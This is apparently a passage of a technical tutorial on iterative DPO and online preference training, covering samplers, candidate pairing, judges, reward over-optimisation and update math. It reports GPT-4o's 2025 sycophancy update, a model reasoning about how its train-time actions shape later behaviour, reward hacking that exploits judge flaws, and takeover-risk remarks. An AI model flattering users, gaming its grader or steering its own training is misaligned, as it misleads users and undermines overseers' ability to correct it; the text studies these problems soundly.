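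Extra pairs from the same prompts are a poor substitute for extra prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets and found that 65 pairs from unseen prompts gave a tiny improvement over fine-tuning. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, training was unstable and the best version of the model was the one from before DPO started. The differences are very small, so this is only weak evidence, but the failure is easy to recognise because the policy gets better at separating its training pairs while its answers to new prompts get worse.

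### Which model writes the responses

The usual choices are to draw both responses from the current policy, both from the reference model, or one from each. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how this choice affects the speed of training. They define the error on a pair as the true difference in reward minus the difference that the policy implies through the DPO formula, and training should bring it to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues prove these limits on the error after T updates:

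```
both responses drawn uniformly:                error ≤ 0.588^T
mixture guided by the true reward:             error ≤ 0.5^(2^T − 1)
mixture guided by the policy's implied reward: error ≤ 0.611^(2^T − 1)
```

After five updates, the first limit is 0.07 and the third is about 0.0000002. Shi and colleagues also give a three-response example where uniform sampling cannot reach the faster rate.

The mixtures are faster because they correct for the shape of the logistic function. DPO compares preference probabilities, which hardly change with the reward once one response is much better than the other, so a mistake about a large difference produces too small a correction. For a reward difference z, the slope of the logistic function is 1/(2 + e^z + e^−z), so drawing each pair in proportion to 2 + e^z + e^−z cancels the slope. Uniformly drawn pairs supply the 2. The other terms come from pairs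 that draw one response with a weight that rises with its reward and the other with a weight that falls with it. Picking the best and worst of several candidates roughly imitates this second kind of pair, which gives that common practice some theoretical support.

Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version draws ordinary pairs from the current policy. It also adds pairs in which one response comes from a distribution pushed further from the reference model than the current policy is, and the other comes from a blend of the policy and the reference model. Generating these added pairs requires running both models for every token. Shi and colleagues trained with each sampler for three rounds on two sets of prompts. The table gives the final win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

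| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Practical mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain came from switching from the reference model to the current policy. On the second set of prompts, the mixture's lead over the current policy is smaller than the variation between training runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and computed the win rates, so the results don't show whether they would hold under another judge. The proofs also assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter and contributes to each update, whereas a real training loop samples only a few responses per prompt. They therefore cover how fast a policy learns about responses it has seen, but not how it finds new ones.

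Responses the policy didn't generate can demonstrate behaviour it lacks, but the two responses in a pair may then differ in who wrote them as well as in quality. When training their model to refuse dangerous requests, Index SLM's developers first tried human-written refusals as the preferred responses, then switched to refusals the model wrote itself under a special instruction. They don't report figures, but a likely advantage is that both responses in a pair are in the model's own style, so the main difference to learn is the refusal. A developer can spot mismatched data by checking how probable the responses are under the current policy.

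Using the policy's own responses assumes that the model does not choose them for their effect on its training. However, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about that effect unprompted.

### How many candidates, and how random

Suppose the policy gives an excellent response with probability 0.001. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.999^n. The table shows this chance alongside a more ordinary benefit of extra candidates, a higher best score. The last column gives the best candidate's average distance above the mean, in standard deviations, if scores follow a normal distribution. The worst candidate is on average equally far below the mean.

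| Candidates | Chance of seeing the rare response | Average position of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 200 | 18% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 |

The best score rises quickly at first and then slowly, while the rare response remains unlikely until the number of samples approaches a thousand. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 samples. But a loop covers many prompts. If the same kind of response has this probability on each of 10,000 prompts, drawing 16 samples per prompt will produce it on about 160 of them. That helps only if the policy can apply what it learns from those prompts to the rest.

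The compute needed for generation rises in proportion to the number of candidates. For UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts, 16 candidates each means nearly a million responses, eight times as many as two each. A reward model scores each response once, but a judge that compares every pair would need 120 comparisons per prompt. The DPO updates take the same compute if each prompt still supplies one pair. With too few candidates, the preferred responses score barely above the policy's average, and many prompts don't reach the minimum gap.

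Temperature controls how much the candidates differ. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the less likely one falls to 6% at a temperature of 0.8 and rises to 14% at 1.2. A response contains hundreds of these choices, so a modest change in temperature can make an unusual response far rarer or more common.

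At a temperature of 1.0, the samples follow the policy's own distribution. Lower temperatures give cleaner text, but the candidates may be so alike that the judge's choice between them is mostly noise. Higher temperatures give more variety but also more broken responses, which then become the rejected responses in very easy pairs. LLM-jp-4's developers combined a temperature of 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This removes many garbled continuations, but it also rules out any response that needs an excluded token, however many candidates the developer draws.

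### Choosing two candidates

In random pairing, the developer takes any two candidates and the judge labels them. In best-against-worst selection, the developer has all the candidates scored and keeps the highest and lowest. With 16 candidates, the average gap between those two scores is about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. 01.AI required a wide gap because it makes an error in the scores less likely to have reversed the label. LLM-jp-4's developers, whose judge scored most responses from 1 to 10, kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points more than the worst.

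More candidates can make this method worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on best-against-worst pairs, raising the number of candidates per prompt from 5 to 200. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance clearly declined as the number grew, and none of the other three models improved steadily. To find out which response in the pair was responsible, they took 200 candidates per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those scoring nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

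The best results came from a preferred response at or near the top and a rejected one about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the candidates at plus and minus two standard deviations gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 points more than pairing the best with the worst. The win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response was too close to the preferred one, at plus one standard deviation. The best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six sets whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably obviously broken, so a policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about good answers. A loss that falls very fast while win rates on new prompts stay flat is therefore a warning sign.

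Their remedy is to pair the best of all the candidates with the worst of five chosen at random. With 400 candidates, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for best against worst. But an earlier team had reached 48.2% with best-against-worst pairs from only five candidates. The two teams' training runs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the other 395 candidates added very little. Xiao and colleagues treat the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.8 for the worst of 16. Yi-Lightning's 16 candidates were therefore probably too few for the problem to arise.

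Length bias is harder to remove, because a wide score gap protects against random errors in the scores but not against a consistent preference for long answers. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. The preferred response will on average be about a third of a standard deviation longer than the rejected one in a random pair, and more than one standard deviation longer in a best-against-worst pair from 16 candidates. LLM-jp-4's developers discarded pairs in which one response was over 1.5 times as long as the other. That rule removes extreme cases, but a dataset in which every preferred response is 1.4 times as long as the rejected one would pass. Developers can detect the problem before training by comparing the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, and afterwards by checking whether the model's answers have steadily lengthened.

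Random pairs can work as well as pairs chosen by a more elaborate rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared them with a rule that picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's implied reward. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, random pairs often matched or exceeded the rule's win rates, though one model was more prone to losing general ability with them. The rule doesn't use the judge's scores, so this isn't a direct test of best-against-worst selection. In a closer test by Khaki and colleagues, cited in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), pairing the best candidate with a random other one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

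### Why the preferred response matters more

Pan and colleagues looked for the reason by varying each half of the pair separately. They gave each prompt five responses, drawn from existing datasets and other models and ranked by a reward model, then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7% before DPO. With UltraFeedback prompts, it rose to the following levels:

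| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the result by nearly 11 points, compared with about 3 for changing the rejected one. These changes also alter the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effects. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added about 1 point when the preferred responses were held constant. A wider gap still has some value, since pairing the best response with the worst gave the highest win rate on both of their datasets.

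They explain the asymmetry with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws:

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · ( π_preferred(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x) )^(1/β)
```

Here π_preferred and π_rejected are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the data. The policy moves towards responses that are more common among the preferred than among the rejected. Replacing a bad rejected response with a terrible one has little effect on the result, because it changes the ratio mainly for responses that the preferred distribution rarely contains. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the ratio is close to one everywhere and the policy stays near the reference model. This may be why Tang and colleagues gained so little from pairs in which their finished policy wrote both responses, even though the responses were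 good.

Online DPO still depends on good preferred responses when only the rejected ones are drawn from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that if the preferred responses stay fixed and beta is small, this form of online DPO is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on them. In their UltraFeedback test, online DPO of this form reached 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%.

Pan and colleagues found that mixing on-policy responses into a fixed dataset helped more when the preferred responses were good. With high-quality preferred responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave 39.2%. With low-quality ones, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. However, the high-quality mixture lost about 2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They stopped at 20% because earlier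 work had found that too much on-policy data can destabilise training, so they didn't test a loop in which the policy writes every response. In such a loop, the preferred response can be no better than the policy's best candidate, and it will be worse whenever the judge fails to pick that candidate.

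## Judging the responses

The judge decides which candidate the policy learns from. Because the updated policy generates the next batch, a wrong judgment also affects later rounds. Judges differ in price, speed and the mistakes they tend to make.

| Judge | Cost and speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | The most expensive; days or weeks per batch | Carelessness, disagreement, a liking for long or flattering answers |
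| Reward model | Needs labelled comparisons first, then one quick pass per response | Wrong scores for responses unlike those it learned from; length bias |
| Language-model judge | No labels needed; a large one can cost more to run than the policy | Favours a position or a longer answer; small models often guess |
| The policy itself | No second model to train or load | Shares the policy's own misconceptions; gives most responses the same score |
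| Program | Usually the cheapest and fastest | Rejects right answers in an unexpected format; accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning |

A program is the natural judge when an answer can be checked, but most requests have no such answer. People can't judge responses as fast as a large training loop produces them. At a minute each, one person would need about eight working years to read a million responses. So developers usually have people label some comparisons and let a model judge the rest.

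A small language model is a poor substitute for a reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) treated the preferences of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the truth and measured how often other judges agreed with them. A reward model agreed 82.4% of the time. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompted to choose between two responses, agreed 52.2% of the time, barely above chance. Fine-tuning it as a judge raised this to 68.3%. The prompted judge's stated probabilities also differed from its actual accuracy by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the reward model. Guo and colleagues got good results from a prompted judge, but they used a much larger model.

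### When the policy judges itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used the model being trained as its own judge. After some training on human-annotated examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote several responses to each prompt and used a scoring prompt to rate them out of five. These scores determined the preference pairs for the next round of DPO. Judging is itself an instruction-following task, so a policy that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge.

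The method requires the policy to tell its responses apart. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Mistral-7B with about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the model gave more than 80% of its responses a score of 4. If scores were independent, all four candidates would get a 4 on about 41% of prompts, leaving no pair to train on. The real share is probably higher, since responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

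Xu and colleagues labelled pairs of responses without judging them. They instructed the policy to write one response that deserved 10 out of 10 and another that deserved a lower score, then used those intended scores as the label. The lower score rose from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the two responses became harder to tell apart. The policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval, although it had first gone through ordinary offline preference training on labels from another source. Nothing in the procedure checks that the "10" is better than the "9". Self-judging has a similar weakness at any model size, because a model that writes a false claim out of ignorance will probably not mark it down.

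### Why a separate judge can help without adding data

A separate judge helps even when it learns from the same comparisons as an offline policy. This is still puzzling, because neither the judge nor the fresh responses add any human judgments, and processing data cannot increase the information it contains, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model can express exactly the same set of preferences as the policy. DPO picks the policy whose implied reward makes the labels most probable. RLHF picks the reward that makes the labels most probable, then finds the optimal policy for it. Under these assumptions, both methods arrive at the same reward and therefore the same policy. Online training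 does better in practice, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. If a simple rule separates good responses from bad ones, a reward model needs relatively few comparisons to learn it. Training the policy against that reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Offline DPO has the harder task of choosing among all possible policies using the same comparisons. Reward models are often as large as the policy and could express complicated rules, but Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks still tend to need fewer examples to learn simple ones.

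A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the tests. The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. The reward model had the same starting point and training comparisons as the offline policy, plus one layer that outputs a score. For online training, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

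| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training steps don't explain the gap, since two passes of offline DPO still left the smaller model well short. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either. Nearly tripling it for online training raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. When the team replaced the varied original comparisons with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote every response and GPT-4o labelled them, an online round after offline DPO still added more than 8 points.

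Experiments with reward models give direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When reward models picked the best of up to 25 responses from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model did nearly as well as one of the policy's own size. Giving a small policy a larger reward model did not help.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. The team tested this on two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and a round of online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a response appear, in order, in a hidden human summary. Judging perfectly would require knowing that summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training scored 0.352, compared with 0.354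 for the offline policy it started from.

The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model can't predict overlap with a summary it has never seen, so its labels were probably poor. Under almost any theory, poor labels would prevent a gain. The two-word test is less confounded, though GPT-4o wrote the compared responses, labelled them and scored the results.

On held-out comparisons, a policy's implied reward usually predicts labels less accurately than a separate reward model does. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the policy having to learn something as complex as generating good responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this step of the argument in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proving that the policy doesn't need to learn this. It can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability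 of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), so a probability that starts out negligible can stay negligible.

They demonstrated this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, but it never produced a valid route itself. A separate reward model was 98.0% accurate.

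Razin and colleagues blame the policy's dependence on exact wording. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the implied reward of a good answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which paraphrases tend to share. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the policies' implied rewards did as well or better.

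Both accounts favour using a separate judge in most training loops, because fresh responses are mostly new wordings of answers to familiar kinds of prompt. They differ on when the judge's advantage should disappear.

### How much of the gain comes from the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the judge's contribution by giving an offline method a separate judge as well. They used Pythia 2.8B as the policy and about 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the ground truth for both the labels and the final scores. The preference model (a reward model whose scores are converted to probabilities by the Bradley–Terry rule) started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs.

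Iterative DPO used this preference model in a loop of three rounds. Each round covered a third of the prompts, with eight candidates per prompt and best-against-worst pairs. The offline method, distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O), generates no responses. It has the preference model estimate the probability p that each preferred response in the fixed dataset really is better, then mixes this with the original label:

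```
target = α + (1 − α) · p
loss   = − target · log P(y⁺ preferred) − (1 − target) · log P(y⁻ preferred)
```

Here the two preference probabilities come from the policy through the DPO formula. With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0.5 and a pair that the preference model rates at 60%, the target is 80%, so training stops widening the gap between the responses once the policy's probability reaches 80%. With an ordinary label, the target is 100%, which the policy can approach but never reach.

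The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. It includes two variants of the loop from a separate comparison. One replaced the separate preference model with the policy's implied reward, and the other trained on the preference model's probabilities.

| Method | Fresh responses | Separate judge | Average win rate | Training time |
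|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, self-judged | Yes | No | 66.8% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | Yes | Yes | 74.3% | not reported |

The paper's abstract says DP3O performs comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. The time saving is real, but in this experiment DP3O closed only about half the gap, 4.7 of 9.4 points, and about a third when measured by average gain in true reward. It came closer to iterative DPO in comparisons against the starting model, winning 82.7% to iterative DPO's 84.3%. The two methods performed similarly in a larger test with Mistral-7B.

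Adding a separate judge to ordinary DPO gained 4.7 points, adding fresh responses gained 3.5, and adding both gained 9.4. This suggests the two matter about equally, but the experiment used one small policy and one dataset, and the balance may well differ elsewhere. In Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test, the offline policy gained little despite training on a separate judge's verdicts, so such verdicts aren't always enough.

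The separate model may help partly because it is worse at memorising. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on random labels, a DPO policy fitted the labels almost perfectly, while a preference model built on the same network stayed at chance. In Pythia 1.4B, the output layer that produces the policy's token probabilities has about 103 million parameters, while the layer that produces the preference model's score has about 2,000.

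### How a loop compounds a bad judge's errors

A separate judge is useful only if the comparisons it is based on are good enough. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment after flipping some of the labels. The figures are again average win rates.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
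| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the loop still beat offline DPO by 5 points. When 45% were flipped, the loop made the model much worse. Its policy won only 16.8% of comparisons with the starting model, whereas the offline DPO policy won 52.1%, which is about even.

The 45% condition is harsher than its flip rate suggests, because about 30% of labels disagreed with the ground-truth model even before the flips. Zhang and colleagues had drawn the labels at random from that model's preference probabilities. After the flips, only about 52% of labels agreed with it. In a fixed dataset, errors like these mostly cancel. For example, a pair that pushes the policy towards longer answers may be offset by one that pushes it towards shorter answers, so the policy's general behaviour hardly changes.

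A judge trained on such labels will still end up with some slight, arbitrary preference, perhaps for a turn of phrase, and it applies that preference to every new pair, so its errors all go in the same direction. After the first round, the policy won only 24.4% of comparisons with the starting model. If the judge's verdicts had been random, that figure should have stayed near 50%, so the judge must have been consistently wrong in one direction.

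Several features of the loop probably made this worse. Iterative DPO turns the judge's probabilities into binary labels, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. Picking the best and worst of eight candidates selects the pairs in which the arbitrary preference is strongest. The update then makes the favoured kind of response more common, and the next round starts from the updated policy with the same judge. DP3O avoided most of the problem because an uncertain preference model gives probabilities near one half, which barely change the policy.

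A developer can check for this problem before the first round by holding out some comparisons and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. Agreement close to 50% means the judge has learned almost nothing, and running the loop is then likely to do more harm than training offline.

### Over-optimisation

Even a good judge is accurate only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that point. They treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth and had it label 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n responses and keeping the one it scored highest, and tracked the gold model's score.

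The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Simple formulas fit the curves well. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

```
best of n:                true score = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning:   true score = d · (a − b · log d)
```

The constant a describes how fast the true score improves at first, and b describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

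Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. Much like stopping early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

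The reason for the decline is easiest to see in best-of-n selection. A judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours responses that are good and also responses whose error happens to be large and positive. If both quality and error follow normal distributions and are independent,

```
true gain = apparent gain · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))
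```

When the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. More candidates still help, because the true gain keeps growing, though more slowly than the score.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one response in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the judge. A wider search finds it as often as an excellent response of the same rarity, and the judge picks the worthless one whenever it compares the two. Training on that pair then makes the exploit more common in the next round.

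Gao and colleagues think the decline in their experiments came mostly from using reward models on answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. That rule does no harm until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve, as Tang and colleagues' offline policies did. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that also accounts for the number of comparisons used to train the judge. With a 70-billion-parameter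 model as the ground truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It could help a developer decide whether to pay for more comparisons or stop training sooner.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments treat a large reward model's judgments as the truth. In real training, the people who supply the judgments can also reward the wrong thing. In a well-known case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

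The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

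A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at that moment, and people often like being agreed with. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says that nobody had told the people testing OpenAI's update before release to look for sycophancy, though some of them felt that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial had responded well. That trial probably had the same flaw as the reward signal, since both relied on what users liked in the short term.

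OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal, or whether the policy had passed the kind of over-optimisation peak that Gao and colleagues describe. They did anticipate this kind of failure, noting that labels can differ from what people really want and that an experiment with a gold reward model can't capture that difference.

### Refreshing the judge

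The most direct remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new judgments on the current policy's responses and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its true score is b · d · log k higher than if it covers that distance in one stage. Going from one stage to four therefore gains as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant across stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

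*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy using PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. Most results are averages over eight runs.

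Updating the reward model with new comparisons helped a great deal. With the first reward model, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive, even when the latest reward model was trained only on the latest comparisons. That model had no more data than the first, so the gain must have come from newer responses. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked even better, partly because it gave the reward model up to four times as much data.

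Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again as the policy moved beyond the responses in the training data. A developer therefore has to keep updating the reward model as long as the policy keeps changing.

Refreshing the judge early also matters. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, one that had over-optimised usually failed to recover, even with a better judge. By then its responses had also become less varied, so the new judge had fewer distinct responses to compare. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned starting model was the most reliable option, although it discards what the policy has already learned.

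These models are very small, and the gold model supplied new labels for free. With human labels, refreshing the judge is the expensive part of the loop. Retraining the judge on its own labels wouldn't replace this, because it would add no new judgments.

### Ensembles and human checks

An ensemble is a precaution that takes less compute. The developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score for each response. A response that only one model overrates then no longer gets the top score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for cases where a larger reward model isn't practical.

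The evidence for ensembles is mixed. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging their scores did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With the larger, 160-million-parameter reward models, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the comparisons. But every member has to be run on every response, and members trained on similar labels are likely to share their worst errors. If they all overrate long answers, even the lowest score will be too high. A later approach is to build a reward model that represents its own uncertainty.

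Neither remedy detects when the true score has started to fall. To detect this, people who had no part in producing the training signal need to compare the new policy's responses with an earlier version's. Detecting a large failure takes few comparisons. With 100, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, so a check after the first round of Zhang and colleagues' noisy loop would have shown that a policy winning 24% was getting worse. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 400 comparisons. No controlled experiment described here measures how much such checks improve a loop. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the people doing the checks need explicit instructions about what to look for, and that a developer has to be willing to act on the results when other measures look good.

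Better judges may also stop being enough once policies can deceive them. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with the claim that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview from that month in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model games its grading, to help for the next few generations of models. However, he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

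## Updating the model and refreshing its responses

Once the judge has labelled a batch of pairs, the developer updates the policy on them. Each update makes the existing responses a little more out of date, so the developer must decide how many updates to make before generating new ones.

### One DPO update in numbers

For a single pair, DPO works with a margin m, which measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one:

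```
m        = β · [ change in log π(y⁺|x)  −  change in log π(y⁻|x) ]
loss     = −log σ(m)
gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]
```

Both changes are relative to the reference model. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with strength σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. Suppose training makes the preferred response 7.4 times as likely, a rise of 2 in log-probability, and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, a fall of 3.

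| | At the start | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, change in log-probability | 0 | +2 |
| Rejected response, change in log-probability | 0 | −3 |
| Margin with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Weight on further change, σ(−m) | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so a different value on the first batch usually means a bug, such as the wrong reference model. A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round gets more weight (0.62 at a margin of −0.5). That helps when the label is right, but it gives mislabelled pairs extra influence.

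The preferred response can lose probability too. If its log-probability falls by 5 while the rejected one's falls by 10, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474. Both probabilities fell in Tang and colleagues' offline policies. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the rejected response. As its probability nears zero, the loss becomes far more sensitive to that probability than to the preferred response's, so training mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response. Because the two responses usually share words and patterns, this lowers the preferred one's probability as well.

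In a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 responses, Yan and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair began with a fairly high probability, as on-policy responses do. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that preferred responses lost little probability in their training loops with real models, and that adding a loss term to raise this probability directly did not help.

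### Policy-gradient updates

Policy-gradient methods use the judge's scores directly. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, gives each an advantage (how much better it did than the others), and changes its probability in proportion:

```
leave-one-out:  A_i = r_i − average score of the other responses
GRPO:           A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation
update:         move along the average of  A_i · ∇log π(y_i|x)
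```

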